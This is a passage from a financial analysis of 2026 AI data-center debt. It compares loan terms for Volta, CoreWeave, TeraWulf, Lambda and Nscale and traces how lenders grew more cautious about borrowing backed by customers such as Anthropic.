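Volta would use $3.7 billion of the package to buy about 36,000 Nvidia chips. It would set aside the other $1.3 billion as cash to support letters of credit, which are bank promises to pay, for its data center lease. Volta would have to use this borrowed cash to give its landlord the kind of assurance that Google provides at Hawesville, at a cost of about $150 million a year before any interest the cash earned.

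JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, which led the deal, agreed to underwrite the $1.3 billion but not the chip loan. They would lend any part of the $1.3 billion that investors did not. Banks normally underwrite the whole package so that the borrower gets its money regardless of demand, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *不再兜底 高盛摩通拒絕承銷一筆SI晶片貸款*.

DiMauro and Hoffman saw the deal's credit-rating provision as another sign of lenders' "skittishness", but it is unclear what the provision required. Neither loan had a rating, so the provision may have required Volta to get one, or it may have adjusted the terms if a rating changed.

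The outcome of the chip loan is also unclear. Lenders had until 14 October to commit. In early December, Cape Fear Advisors' tables of completed and pending AI hardware deals did not list Volta.

Anthropic's credit explains only part of the difference between Volta's 11% to 12% and the 7% to 8% that TeraWulf might pay. Volta is less than a year old, and most of its loan would buy chips. Its contract with Anthropic lasts six years, so lenders could not count on Anthropic's payments if they had to extend the loan. Hawesville's lenders would have a 20-year lease and a building that another company could use. Still, Volta's loan shows that having Anthropic as a customer does not by itself make debt cheap.

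### From oversubscribed deals to higher rates

Investors placed more than $11 billion of orders for TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Crypto Miner Evokes ‘Barbarians at the Gate’ With Huge Junk Deal* (2025) called the sale the biggest junk bond sale led by a single Wall Street firm since the buyout of RJR Nabisco in 1989. Morgan Stanley would need about $17 billion of orders for the $5 billion Hawesville bond to match the 2025 ratio of orders to bonds sold.

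Investor demand was still strong in the spring of 2026. In April, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, increased a sale of bonds and convertible securities by $1 billion. A week later it sold another $1 billion of bonds without holding meetings to pitch them, The Information reported. In May it borrowed $3.1 billion through a loan that relied on customers without investment-grade ratings. Demand was high enough that CoreWeave cut the loan's interest rate by half a percentage point during the sale, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*.

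By the summer, lenders wanted higher interest rates. CoreWeave first offered 4.25 to 4.50 percentage points above the benchmark on a $2.6 billion loan, but had to raise that to 5.50 points. Bloomberg reported, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) noted, that the loan was partly for capacity that Anthropic would use. CoreWeave still received more orders than it needed, so lenders had money available.

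The clearest sign of the change is the pricing of two CoreWeave loans that rely on payments from Meta. In March, CoreWeave paid 2.25 points above SOFR on the floating-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan. In late November, banks were marketing a $4.3 billion loan at 3.25 points above a benchmark, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). The loans may differ in other ways, but an extra point with the same customer suggests that lenders had become more cautious about AI debt generally.

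| Date | Borrower and amount | Whose payments or support lenders rely on | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TeraWulf, $3.2 billion | Fluidstack, with Google's support | 7.75% |
| March 2026 | CoreWeave, $8.5 billion | Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points on the floating part |
| May 2026 | CoreWeave, $3.1 billion | Customers without investment-grade ratings | SOFR + 4.50 points |
| August 2026 | CoreWeave, $2.6 billion | Several customers, reportedly including Anthropic | SOFR + 5.50 points |
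| October 2026 | Lambda, $1.0 billion | Two investment-grade customers | 6.78% |
| October 2026 | Volta, $5.0 billion | Anthropic | SOFR + 6.25–6.50 points, as marketed |
| November 2026 | CoreWeave, $4.3 billion | Meta | Benchmark + 3.25 points, as marketed |

One reason for the change is the amount of debt on offer. Companies had raised about $335 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early July, more than twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures reported by 金融界. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), using a separate count, found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone had raised nearly $302 billion by 22 July. Moody's still considered most of these companies financially very strong but noted a real shift toward borrowing.

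Investors also have many chances to lend against Anthropic's payments. In October, banks began selling a $42 billion loan for Anthropic backed by Broadcom, 李 reported. Funds usually limit how much they lend against one company, so some may have little room left for TeraWulf's bonds.

Lenders have also become more worried about defaults. Goldman Sachs analysts expected about 5% of US leveraged loans to default in 2027, with lenders recovering about 56 cents on the dollar. Those figures imply an average loss of 2.2% a year. The forecast covers all industries, but many investors in leveraged loans also buy AI loans.

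Borrowers with strong customers could still get good terms. Lambda, another company that rents out AI computing, got an investment-grade rating and a fixed rate of 6.78% for its October loan. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) attributed these terms to a structure built around Lambda's customer contracts. Private lenders were also still financing Anthropic projects. In August the investment firm Eagle Point was lending about $1.3 billion toward a $16 billion package for a Texas campus where Google backs the senior debt (Dina, 2026, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*).

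Projects without such support were having more trouble. Cape Fear Advisors found that several deals still waiting for money depended on a supplier's promise, a preliminary agreement or equity that the borrower had not yet raised. One deal, $1.0 billion from Nvidia for the cloud company Nscale, was due around 16 November and still unconfirmed in early December. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that in October Nvidia was separately discussing billions of dollars of guarantees for a 460-megawatt data center that Nscale plans to develop for Anthropic. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic can leave its deal with Nscale if the funding misses a deadline. None of the reported terms at Hawesville gives Anthropic that right, but a failed bond sale would still threaten the schedule.

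TeraWulf's bonds fall between these groups. They are supported by a long lease, a valuable power connection and Google's backstop, but the backstop starts only after construction and could end within months. Each extra percentage point of interest on $5 billion would cost TeraWulf $50 million a year. At 8.5%, the rate on the part of Anthropic's TPU debt that Broadcom did not guarantee, interest would be $425 million, and the first full year's income would cover it about 1.5 times. At 11.5%, in the middle of Volta's range, interest would be $575 million, leaving only about $45 million of that income to repay principal.
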